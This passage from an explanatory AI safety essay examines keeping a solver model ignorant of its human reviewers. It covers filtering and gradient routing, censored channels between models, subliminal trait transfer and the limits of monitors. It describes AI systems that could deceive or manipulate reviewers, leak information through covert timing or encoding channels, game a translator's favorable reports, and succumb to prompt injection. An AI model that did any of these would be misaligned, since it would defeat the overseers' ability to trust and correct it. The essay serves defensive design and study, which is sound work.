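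Shah mostly accepted that ignorance of people would make a somewhat superhuman solver safer, because a system has to model people to deceive them. But he worried that a far more capable solver with goals would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might then learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such ignorance forever.

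These objections rule out treating ignorance as a permanent guarantee. They are weaker against using it to reduce risk for a limited time, because an audit loses its independence gradually as the solver learns about the auditors. Christiano conceded that hiding information defeats the particular arguments he had given for thinking the honesty problem is hard, and said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed. A developer who wants the limited benefit has to know how much the solver has learned about the auditors.

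### Testing for ignorance

By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was that researchers might be able to check whether a system had one. He thought that with 20 years of serious effort, they might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system was modeling people to manipulate them or for a legitimate purpose. A ban on all human modeling would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

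The discussion that followed Christiano's essay describes one possible check as a game between the solver and an adversary, which is a second learning system. The adversary reads the solver's internal states, the lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and tries to extract some fact *X* about people. The developers train the solver to do its task while making the adversary fail.

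The game is a practical way to reduce mutual information, which for a fact *X* and an internal state *Z* is

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z).

H(X) is the uncertainty about *X*, in bits, before anyone looks at the state, and H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose *X* is whether a certain reviewer reads appendices, and yes and no are equally likely, so H(X) is 1 bit. If the adversary can use the state to guess correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits. If the state leaves the probability at 50%, the mutual information is zero, which means the state contains no information about this habit.

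The calculation works only if *X* could have turned out differently. A cryptographer can draw a new key for every trial, but developers can't repeat training in worlds where people are different. People's dislike of waiting is a fixed fact, so H(X) is zero, and the formula gives zero mutual information even for a solver that encodes it.

Developers could instead measure how much the states reduce the adversary's uncertainty, but this works only if the adversary can't already answer without them. An adversary that has learned that people dislike waiting can give that answer without using the solver's states. Training it on questions about people makes this worse, because it learns the facts from the training. Developers could restrict its training time or computing power, but a weak adversary may miss knowledge that the solver stores in a form that is hard to decode. The game encourages this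 kind of storage, because the solver gets the same reward for hiding a fact as for not having it.

The test would work better on facts that the developers invent. They could toss a coin to assign one of two habits to each of 1,000 fictional reviewers, give the list only to the translator, and see whether an adversary can recover it from the solver's states. Without a leak, the adversary would guess about 500 habits correctly and very rarely more than 550, so 600 correct guesses would be strong evidence of a leak. The test would detect leaks from the translator to the solver, but not what the solver had learned about people in general from its training data.

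### Removing a topic from a network

Developers can try to build ignorance in, rather than test for it afterwards. The most direct method is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this method to limit what models learned about biology that could help someone make weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models scored at about chance on questions about this biology when they had to judge possible answers one at a time, and their general abilities didn't measurably suffer.

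Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to keep the harmless parts of each document. They removed medical text while trying to preserve the rest of biology, in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents instead lowered performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging for a proposal that needs a powerful solver.

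No filter recognises all the unwanted material. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that is less sensitive to such mistakes. Each training example normally produces small adjustments throughout a network. Gradient routing blocks some of them, so that examples about a chosen topic change only a chosen region, which developers can delete afterwards.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined this into selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. They let articles labelled as biology change only the reserved parts, and used some of the other articles to train the network to work with those parts switched off. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero. The method needed about 5% more computing power than ordinary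 training to reach the same general performance.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge ends up outside the region meant to hold it. They trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the region meant for Spanish, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once labelled examples have made a region specialise in a topic, unlabelled examples of that topic mostly change the same region. This matters for human modeling because nobody could label every sentence that reveals something about people.

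Two methods from 2026 make the removable part a separate module. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. After a single training run, they could switch off any combination of the four. They tested the method in models with up to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training data had no labels, it removed the topics more thoroughly than filtering did. They present it as an application of least privilege, and it does let an operator revoke an ability, much like a permission, by switching off a module.

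The other method works on a finished model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used models made of many small networks, called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. They added new experts, trained the model to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then removed them. In a model with 35 billion parameters, this lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48 percentage points and changed the general knowledge score by less than 3 points. A developer could start with an existing model instead of training a new one.

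The best available measure of how deeply knowledge has been removed is the amount of further training needed to restore it. Several of these studies compared their method with unlearning, which trains a finished model to suppress what it knows.

| Study | Topic removed | Largest model | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Filtered models resisted 300 million tokens on the topic, over ten times as much as models with other safeguards |
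| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 92 million tokens of biology restored the knowledge, against 13 million after unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology and three others | 5 billion | Half a million tokens restored less than after unlearning |
| Jin and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 35 billion | After 250 million tokens of ordinary training, the test score rose from 32% to 43%, against 44% to 78% for the best unlearning method |

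The 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of all the biology in the Wikipedia data, so relearning the subject took almost as much text as learning it the first time, and by that standard the removal was real. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jin and colleagues left the new experts in place during the ordinary training and cut them out afterwards. It shows what a careful developer can do, but not what happens if the reduced model keeps learning by itself.

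These amounts of data are small. The 300 million tokens in the first row are about 0.05% of the model's earlier training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to retrain a model could easily train on more, and they expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good data. Their biology data came from a larger collection of datasets and tests on hazardous knowledge, which cost more than $200,000 to build. Data about people is free and plentiful, so a solver that continues to train on ordinary text, or on tasks that involve people, would not face that shortage.

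Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions on hazardous biology well when given a passage containing the answer. An ignorant solver could likewise use any information about people that the translator's messages contain while the system runs.

### Whether human modeling comes out the same way

All of these studies removed subjects such as hazardous biology, medicine or Spanish, and none tried to remove the ability to model people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents. They contrast this with tendencies that don't depend on precise knowledge, such as producing toxic text, which filtering has failed to remove reliably. Human modeling is partly knowledge, but it comes from nearly all documents. Removing 8% of the data was enough to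 get rid of hazardous biology, whereas removing everything that reveals what people think or want would leave very little text. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

The nearest evidence comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In a typical test, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must predict what Sam thinks is inside. If this ability were confined to one part of a network, developers could perhaps delete it.

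In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) seem at first sight to have found such a place. They looked for parameters that strongly affect theory-of-mind answers, excluded those that matter most for language in general, and overwrote the rest. Changing about 0.001% of the parameters substantially lowered theory-of-mind scores. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average score fell from 62% to 49%.

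The altered models became worse not only at theory of mind but also at repeating a passage and at a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to the mechanism most of these networks use to track word order. They found no set of parameters with the same effect in Jamba, a model that doesn't use this mechanism. The most likely explanation is that they had damaged something needed to follow any long story, including stories about what Sam believes. Deleting those parameters from a solver would make it worse at reading in general without specifically removing its knowledge of people.

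*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner separation. The researchers gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons, the network's basic units, that mattered most. Tasks of the same kind shared about four times as many of these neurons as tasks of different kinds. They then disrupted the neurons for one task and measured the effect on the others.

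| Disrupted neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The bottom row shows that disrupting social neurons did little harm to mathematics or physics, so a developer who wants an ignorant solver could perhaps remove them without losing much ability in those subjects. But the disruption also did little harm to other social tasks, and social reasoning was the least concentrated of the four. Developers would have to find the neurons for many separate social skills, and could easily miss some. Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons in finished models and didn't test whether further training would restore the skills.

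Understanding language may depend on modeling people. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, compared theory of mind with pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, scores on the two were correlated (r = 0.68), and a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language ability did. They also found suggestive evidence inside the networks that the two abilities share mechanisms. If they do, a solver without theory of mind would misread ordinary requests. This is a smaller problem for the translator proposal than for most uses of AI, because the translator can state tasks in a formal notation that leaves nothing to interpretation.

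Even removing theory of mind perfectly would not meet the proposal's requirement, because statistics about people also count as a human model. If a solver has learned that reviewers reject 70% of designs with more than 12 routes and 20% of the others, it can exploit this without representing anyone's beliefs. On present evidence, developers could probably make a language model worse at social reasoning, but they have no demonstrated way to turn one into a solver that knows nothing about people.

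### Solvers that never learned from human text

Developers could also choose a solver that doesn't start from human text. Shah's example was AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned mainly from protein structures measured in laboratories. Biologists chose which proteins to study, so the data reflects human interests a little, but it contains nothing about how a reviewer reads a report. AlphaGo Zero, from the same company, was given even less information about people. It started with only the rules of the board game Go and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

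These systems show that an AI can excel in a difficult field without a human model, but they lack generality. AlphaFold can't decide which protein is worth studying, plan an experiment or explain what its prediction means for a patient. AlphaGo Zero needs complete rules and an unambiguous winner, and its developers would have to train it again for a different game. A participant in the 2021 discussion observed that such methods suit problems a computer could in principle solve by trying every possibility. Garrabrant hoped that researchers could restate tasks such as building a quantum computer as such mathematical questions, but didn't know how. Shah expected that a system would need human examples to learn scientific reasoning in general, because learning it from scratch is so much harder.

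The transit task is narrow enough for this approach, since a solver could improve its networks by testing millions of them in a simulator. But the simulator has to predict which routes passengers will choose and how long they will wait before giving up, and those predictions are a human model. The solver would learn them by trial and error even if nobody described a passenger to it. It would still know nothing about the planners who review its designs. For tasks that serve people, keeping the solver ignorant of its reviewers is more realistic than keeping it ignorant of everyone, though some of what it learns about passengers will also be true of planners.

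## Limiting what passes between the translator and the solver

Suppose developers build a solver that has no knowledge of the planners who review its designs, by keeping information about them out of its training data. The translator has a lot of this information, and it writes every task the solver receives. Unless something limits what information a task can include, the solver may learn about the planners from its tasks.

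### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, as when a company runs its accounts through rented software. The program may do the job badly, or it may pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

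The program could leak the data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file that its owner can read or storing it until the owner next runs the program. Other leaks are harder to spot. The program could encode data in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also alternate between calculating and reading from the disk, so that another program on the same machine can decode a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called the last of these a covert channel. He called the bill a legitimate channel because it is supposed to carry information, though it can carry more than it should.

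The translator can pass information to the solver through a legitimate channel, the task itself, and a covert one, the time at which the task arrives. If the translator can send a task at any second within an hour, its choice of second can convey log₂ 3,600, or nearly 12, bits regardless of the task's content. A censor that forwards tasks only on the hour would close the timing channel.

Lampson's general remedy was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into its channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices. For covert channels, he also allowed the easier option of limiting how much they can carry and accepting the remaining leakage. Limits also help with legitimate channels, and he estimated that a bill in a suitably restricted format would leak only "a few bits or tens of bits".

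### Rushby's encryption device

Rushby designed his encryption device around a limit of this kind. The device sits between a computer and a public network, and it must never let the user's data reach the network unencrypted. A packet of data passes through it as follows:

1. The "red" side, which faces the computer, receives the packet.
2. It sends the user's data to an encryption unit, which passes the scrambled version to the "black" side.
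3. It sends the packet's header, which includes the destination, to the black side along an unencrypted line called the bypass. The black side couldn't deliver the packet without it.
4. The black side sends the packet out over the network.

The red side handles all the unencrypted data, so a bug or a hostile programmer could make it send some of it along the bypass. Its software is too large and complex for engineers to prove that this never happens. Rushby therefore put a censor on the bypass to check that each message looks like a legitimate header. The red side could still leak a little information, for instance through which of two equally valid headers it sends, but Rushby judged that a fairly simple censor could reduce such leaks to an acceptable level.

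The censor works only if there is no way around it. Rushby put the red side, the black side, the encryption unit and the censor in separate boxes, connected only as the design specifies. Users have to trust the encryption hardware as well as the censor. If the parts share one processor, a kernel must keep them apart, and that kernel becomes part of the trusted computing base.

In the AI version, the translator is the red side, the solver is the black side, and the line that carries tasks is the bypass. The translator is large, opaque, and knows about people, but it doesn't have to be trusted to enforce the rule that the solver must not receive more than a set amount of information. Developers can check the censor instead.

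The comparison is weakest at the encryption unit. Most of the data in Rushby's device goes through that unit, because the black side can deliver a packet without decrypting it. The solver needs a readable description of its task, so nearly everything useful must go through the bypass. Only names can stay hidden, as when the solver plans routes for "zone 212" without being told that this is the old quarter.

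Real systems also tolerate small leaks. Routers signal congestion by changing two bits in a packet's header, so encryption can't lock those bits, and someone inside a secure site could use them to communicate with an outsider. Under the encryption standard for internet traffic, two bits per packet is a manageable risk, according to *Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification*, a document from the IETF, which sets internet standards. But a limit on each message doesn't cap the total leak unless the number of messages is also limited. A connection that carries a billion bits per second in 1,500-byte packets sends about 83,000 packets a second, which could leak up to 167,000 bits a second.

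### Counting the bits

Suppose the translator can state a task only by filling in a form with 20 fields, such as the budget or the longest acceptable wait, each with 16 permitted values. Each field carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the form carries at most 80 bits. There are 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, ways to fill it in. Sending 10,000 forms conveys at most 800,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes.

That ceiling holds however the translator encodes a message. Ordinary use would convey much less. If each field has its usual value 90% of the time and the other 15 values are equally likely, each field carries about 0.86 bits and the whole form carries about 17 bits. But the censor can't distinguish ordinary use from a coded message, so developers who don't trust the translator should plan for 80 bits.

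Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries about 1 bit per character, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 (recounted in Teahan and Cleary, 1996, *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*). One form can therefore hold about as much as a sentence of 80 characters, and 10,000 forms as much as a long novel. The figure for long texts is probably lower than Shannon's. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that text keeps getting more predictable as a language model sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. An even longer book would then fit into the same 100 kilobytes, if the solver could predict English well enough to decode it. A solver that had never seen English would first have to be sent the key to the code, which would use up part of the allowance.

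If the translator could write free text instead, a page of 3,000 characters would carry about 3,000 bits as ordinary English, and up to 24,000 if the translator used each character to encode 8 bits. More importantly, a simple censor can't check what free text reveals. It can measure the length of a sentence about noise complaints, but it would need a human model of its own to detect whether the sentence also reveals which planner gives in to complaints.

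The transit task from earlier doesn't fit on the form. With 400 zones there are 159,600 ordered pairs, and at 10 bits per pair the trip counts come to about 200 kilobytes, twice as much as 10,000 forms hold. A translator that altered only the last binary digit of each count, writing 413 trips for 412, could hide 20 kilobytes in data that looks normal. Lampson's remedy works well here. The city's traffic records can go directly to the solver, and the translator then fills in only the 20 fields. The counts still contain information about passengers, but the translator can't add to it.

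### A solver that remembers

Millen (1987) describes models in which information flows from one user to another whenever the second can deduce something about the first's inputs from the outputs the second sees. By that definition, even a form filled in honestly leaks information. If the form requires frequent service in a zone where hardly anyone travels, the solver can deduce that someone cares about the zone for reasons the trip counts don't show.

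A solver that starts afresh with every task can't combine such clues. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between runs, but that was the program that might leak information. In the AI case, the solver's memory matters most. If the solver keeps notes, or if developers train it on the tasks, the limit rises from 80 bits to 100 kilobytes.

Even a tiny part of that could spoil an audit, because the most useful facts about reviewers take few bits to convey. In the earlier example, reviewers reject 70% of designs with more than 12 routes and 20% of the others. If the translator reports each verdict, which takes one bit, then after 20 designs of each kind the solver will have received about 14 rejections in one group and 4 in the other. Those 40 bits are enough for it to learn that reviewers prefer designs with 12 or fewer routes. A censor should therefore block verdicts,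 even though this also deprives the solver of honest criticism.

Choosing which data a model trains on can also influence it. In the preliminary research note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to continue lists with numbers drawn uniformly at random. They estimated how much each number would push a model towards naming a particular favorite animal, such as the elephant, and then left selected numbers out of training. This changed the animals the models named, even though no other model had written the numbers. A translator that only picks tasks from an approved collection could therefore, in principle, influence a solver that trains on them.

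Developers can limit all of this by resetting the solver. If they restore its original state after every 100 tasks, it never holds more than 8,000 bits, or 1 kilobyte, from the forms. Each reset also erases whatever the solver has learned about designing networks.

### What the solver sends back

Rushby's censor checks only what leaves the computer, because the device's rule covers only that direction. The ACCAT Guard, the military message system described earlier, needed a different rule for each direction, and so does the AI proposal. The censor must keep facts about people from reaching the solver, and the rule for the solver's answers must address the harm they could do to people.

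An answer is usually much larger than the task. A transit network might have 60 routes with 25 stops each, chosen from 2,000 possible places, and 150 departures a day on every route, timed to the minute. Describing it takes about 110,000 bits, nearly 1,400 times as many as the form, so an answer limited to 80 bits could not describe the network.

The solver's answer can affect people even if the solver has no model of them. A transport network that minimises average travel time may drop the stops that only a few elderly residents use. Developers who keep only the versions they approve may also select for designs that merely look good, as Kumar and Garrabrant warned.

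The solver may also learn to influence the translator. If its training reward depends on the translator's report on each design, the solver can discover by trial and error which patterns of stops lead to a favorable report. A ban on modeling people doesn't cover this, because the translator isn't a person, but the planners would still receive a misleading report.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, which splits an AI agent into a quarantined model that reads text from strangers and a privileged model that acts. The return direction can stay open because the quarantined model can't take any action itself, whatever it receives. That reasoning doesn't carry over to the translator, because it speaks to the planners. A censor on the return line can at least require a fixed format, with no prose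 or pictures, and send the design to an independent simulator as well as to the translator.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A fixed format can still let other information through. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one language model acquires a trait from another by training on data that seems unrelated to it. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the published study. The researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to prefer a certain animal or tree, had it generate data containing only numbers, and trained a "student" model on that data. The student named the teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. A teacher with harmful tendencies also passed them on, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative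 associations.

The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher the trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter. A gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is proportional to dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to d, whatever the outputs are about. A student that starts from other parameters has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

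Later work disagrees about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced it largely to a shift along a single direction in the model's internal states. The teacher's instructions cause this shift, and the student learns to reproduce it. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, which would explain why traits seldom pass from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect vanished when all of a model's parameters were trained instead of a small add-on. The effect also depended on the standing instructions. In one test with 10,000 lists of numbers, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions it was trained with and in 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

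*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), weakens the case for both limits. They observed subliminal learning after training all the parameters of a small model, and also when the teacher and student were different models. They compared the students with control students whose teachers had no special preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
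|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Using different models therefore reduces the effect but does not reliably remove it. One student in the third row gained 61 points. However, most of these models were small, and the largest gains between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability.

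This matters for the translator proposal if developers train the solver on the translator's forms or the translator on the solver's answers. Ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers hold at most about 120 kilobytes, close to the 100 kilobytes in 10,000 forms. A size limit that is strict enough for a single task may therefore still let a trait through when developers train on thousands of forms. These experiments transmitted preferences and harmful tendencies rather than a human model, but developers would want to keep these traits from spreading too.

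Scrambling the data is an unreliable way for a censor to break the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed it. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how often each number occurred, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

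*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can strengthen related traits in the student, so testing the trained student for the original trait alone may miss the problem. Developers also can't count on a trait fading when each model trains the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits that reached the first student in such a chain declined only slowly. It is safer to build the translator and solver from different base models and not to train either on the other's messages.

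### What a form can't express

Narrow interfaces make some tasks harder and others impossible. Jacob and colleagues measured how this restriction affected their agents, in which the quarantined model could send only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists. For shopping, the quarantined model reduced each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10. For scheduling, it picked time slots from a list. For fixing software, it chose one of about 50 types of bug and gave the numbers of suspicious files and lines. They also tested the agents against instructions hidden in text from strangers.

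| Task | Success with free text | Success with the narrow interface | Attacks that worked with free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixing a bug | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

No attack worked through the narrow interface. The agent performed as well with it on the first two tasks but fixed a third fewer bugs. The researchers attribute the drop to the explanations in the bug reports, which the fixed lists couldn't convey. They also needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked for bugs. The interface stopped only instructions, so a stranger could still get the quarantined model to send false values.

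A form for transit planning would have the same weakness. Suppose that when the planners say "without cutting off the old quarter", they mean that people must still be able to carry shopping home from the Thursday market. If the form has a field for minimum service but none for market days or heavy bags, the translator has to pick the closest value. The solver may then satisfy the form with frequent trains from a station at the top of a long flight of stairs, which would be hard to climb with heavy bags.

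Developers can add a field for stairs, which with 16 possible values would carry 4 more bits per task, or 5 kilobytes over 10,000 tasks. But they have to think of stairs first, and the new field reveals to the solver that stairs matter to people. A formal language could express conditions the developers didn't anticipate, though it would give the translator more ways to hide information. For work such as mediating a dispute, where most of the task is finding out what people mean, there may be no useful form that keeps the solver ignorant of people.

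## Whether "does not manipulate people" is a property that can be enforced

A fixed form can limit what the translator passes to the solver, but the translator also writes to the planners and could manipulate them. Engineers could prove seL4 correct only because they had an exact specification to check it against. The obvious specification for the translator is that it does not manipulate people. A kernel or censor can enforce this only if someone can state it in terms of events that the kernel or censor can observe and prevent.

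### Faults of commission

Engineers first built security kernels to keep secrets. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could also guarantee other properties, such as a machine never doing something dangerous. He concluded that it can guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it shouldn't rather than failing to do something it should.

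The guarantee has the form

for every α in Op*, P(α).

Op is the set of all operations by the kernel or other software, α is any finite sequence of those operations, and P is the safety requirement. Because P holds for every sequence, software outside the kernel can do anything without violating P. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, adds that this works only if P concerns things the kernel controls.

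Ammann's kernel is part of a traffic light controller. It keeps a light from turning green until every conflicting light has been red for a set time, no matter how faulty the rest of the software is. But it can't make that software request a green light, and the safety requirement is still met if drivers wait at a red light all night.

*Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) explains that a kernel influences other programs only through the facilities it does not provide. If it offers no way to send data along a certain line, no program can send any. It can also make a weapon's programs run in the order "ready, aim, fire", but it can't ensure that the aiming program aims well.

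In the transit case, a kernel could stop the translator from contacting the planners by another route, or from reporting on a design before the simulator has tested it. It couldn't make the translator mention that the design drops the stop beside the Thursday market. Developers can partly solve this by having the censor check each report against the design and forward it only if it includes every dropped stop. Sending an incomplete report then becomes a fault of commission. The translator can still send no report, or leave out any fact that the developers didn't think to require.

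### What a monitor can decide from one run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before a forbidden step. His analysis covers kernels, reference monitors and firewalls, and it also applies to a censor that checks messages. He represents each run of the program by a trace, the record of its steps in order. A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

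- It judges each run separately. If Π is the set of runs the program can produce, the program satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in Π, where p is a test of a single run.
- Once a run has become unacceptable, nothing that happens later makes it acceptable. A monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that the program will make up for it.
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps, so there is a moment at which to stop it.

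A policy that meets all three is a safety property, which means that some definite bad event never happens. For example, a rule might forbid a program from sending messages after it reads a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file.

Schneider's example of a rule that a monitor cannot enforce is that a shop must deliver whatever a customer has paid for. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver after taking the money, but the seller can stop and do nothing. It is never too late to deliver, so no finite record proves a violation.

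Adding a deadline of 60 seconds turns the rule into a safety property, because a missed deadline is a definite event. A monitor still can't enforce it, since the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the seller. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) accounts for this by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor could observe that the translator's report was late but couldn't prevent it. The planners could treat a missing report as a rejection of the design, but the translator could then veto any design by not reporting.

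### Properties of several runs

Secrecy fails the first of Schneider's conditions. Suppose a program holds a secret bit *x* and prints a random bit *y*. It has four possible runs (*x*, *y*), which are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and *y* reveals nothing about *x*. Then add a monitor that stops the program whenever the two bits differ. Only (0,0) and (1,1) can finish. Neither run leaked the secret before, but now anyone who sees *y* knows *x*. Whether a run leaks the secret depends on which other runs were possible, and the monitor has information about only one run.

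A monitor can therefore prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule that also blocks harmless runs. At the extreme, a rule that forbids every run prevents all leaks.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave a general theory of such policies. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. The standard example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider sees. For a program with no randomness, this means any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) expresses noninterference in a formal logic.

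Engineers can still check a hyperproperty, but observing one run isn't enough. They can analyse the program's code, which determines all its possible runs, or execute two copies that differ only in the secret. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for proving and monitoring such properties. A single pair of runs can expose a violation of noninterference, but without a proof, even a million matching pairs don't rule one out.

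### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They count a system as intending a behavior if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. They see problems with requiring intent, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. But a definition without it would include accidents, such as a system trying a harmful, covert action once while exploring at random.

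One test of intent compares an action with its alternatives. Roughly, a system intends an action if it could have done something else and no alternative was better according to its own model of the world and its own goals. Whether a message counts as intended therefore depends on what other messages the system could have sent.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues also require intent, defining manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more emphasis on covertness, describing manipulation as influence that often hides the influencer's intentions.

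Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. A true statement can deceive in this sense. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. Anthropic treats influence that the person would be upset to learn about as a warning sign of manipulation. To apply either test, a monitor would need to know how the person would react to information they don't have.

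Anthropic uses these definitions to guide training and the model's own judgment. It acknowledges on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior might not always match the document. The document also lists a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. They restrict only what Claude does, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing, much as a program can satisfy a safety property by halting. Honesty is not on the list, although Anthropic wants it to work almost like an absolute rule.

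Lawmakers can define manipulation by its results instead. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. That is useful to a court, which can examine what happened afterwards, but a censor has to decide before the planners read the message. Even afterwards, showing harm means working out how the person would have fared without the message, which is another comparison with a run that didn't happen.

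Carroll and colleagues object to the simpler rule of banning all intentional influence. Nearly every AI system in contact with people influences them, they argue, often because that is its job. For instance, a program that chooses mathematics exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe. A translator forbidden to change what the planners believe about a design can't report on it.

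### Two translators and one sentence

Suppose the solver's network shortens the average journey but drops the market stop, and the translator is allowed to add a one-sentence summary to the figures. Two translators, A and B, write the same true sentence: "The new network cuts the average journey from 41 to 34 minutes."

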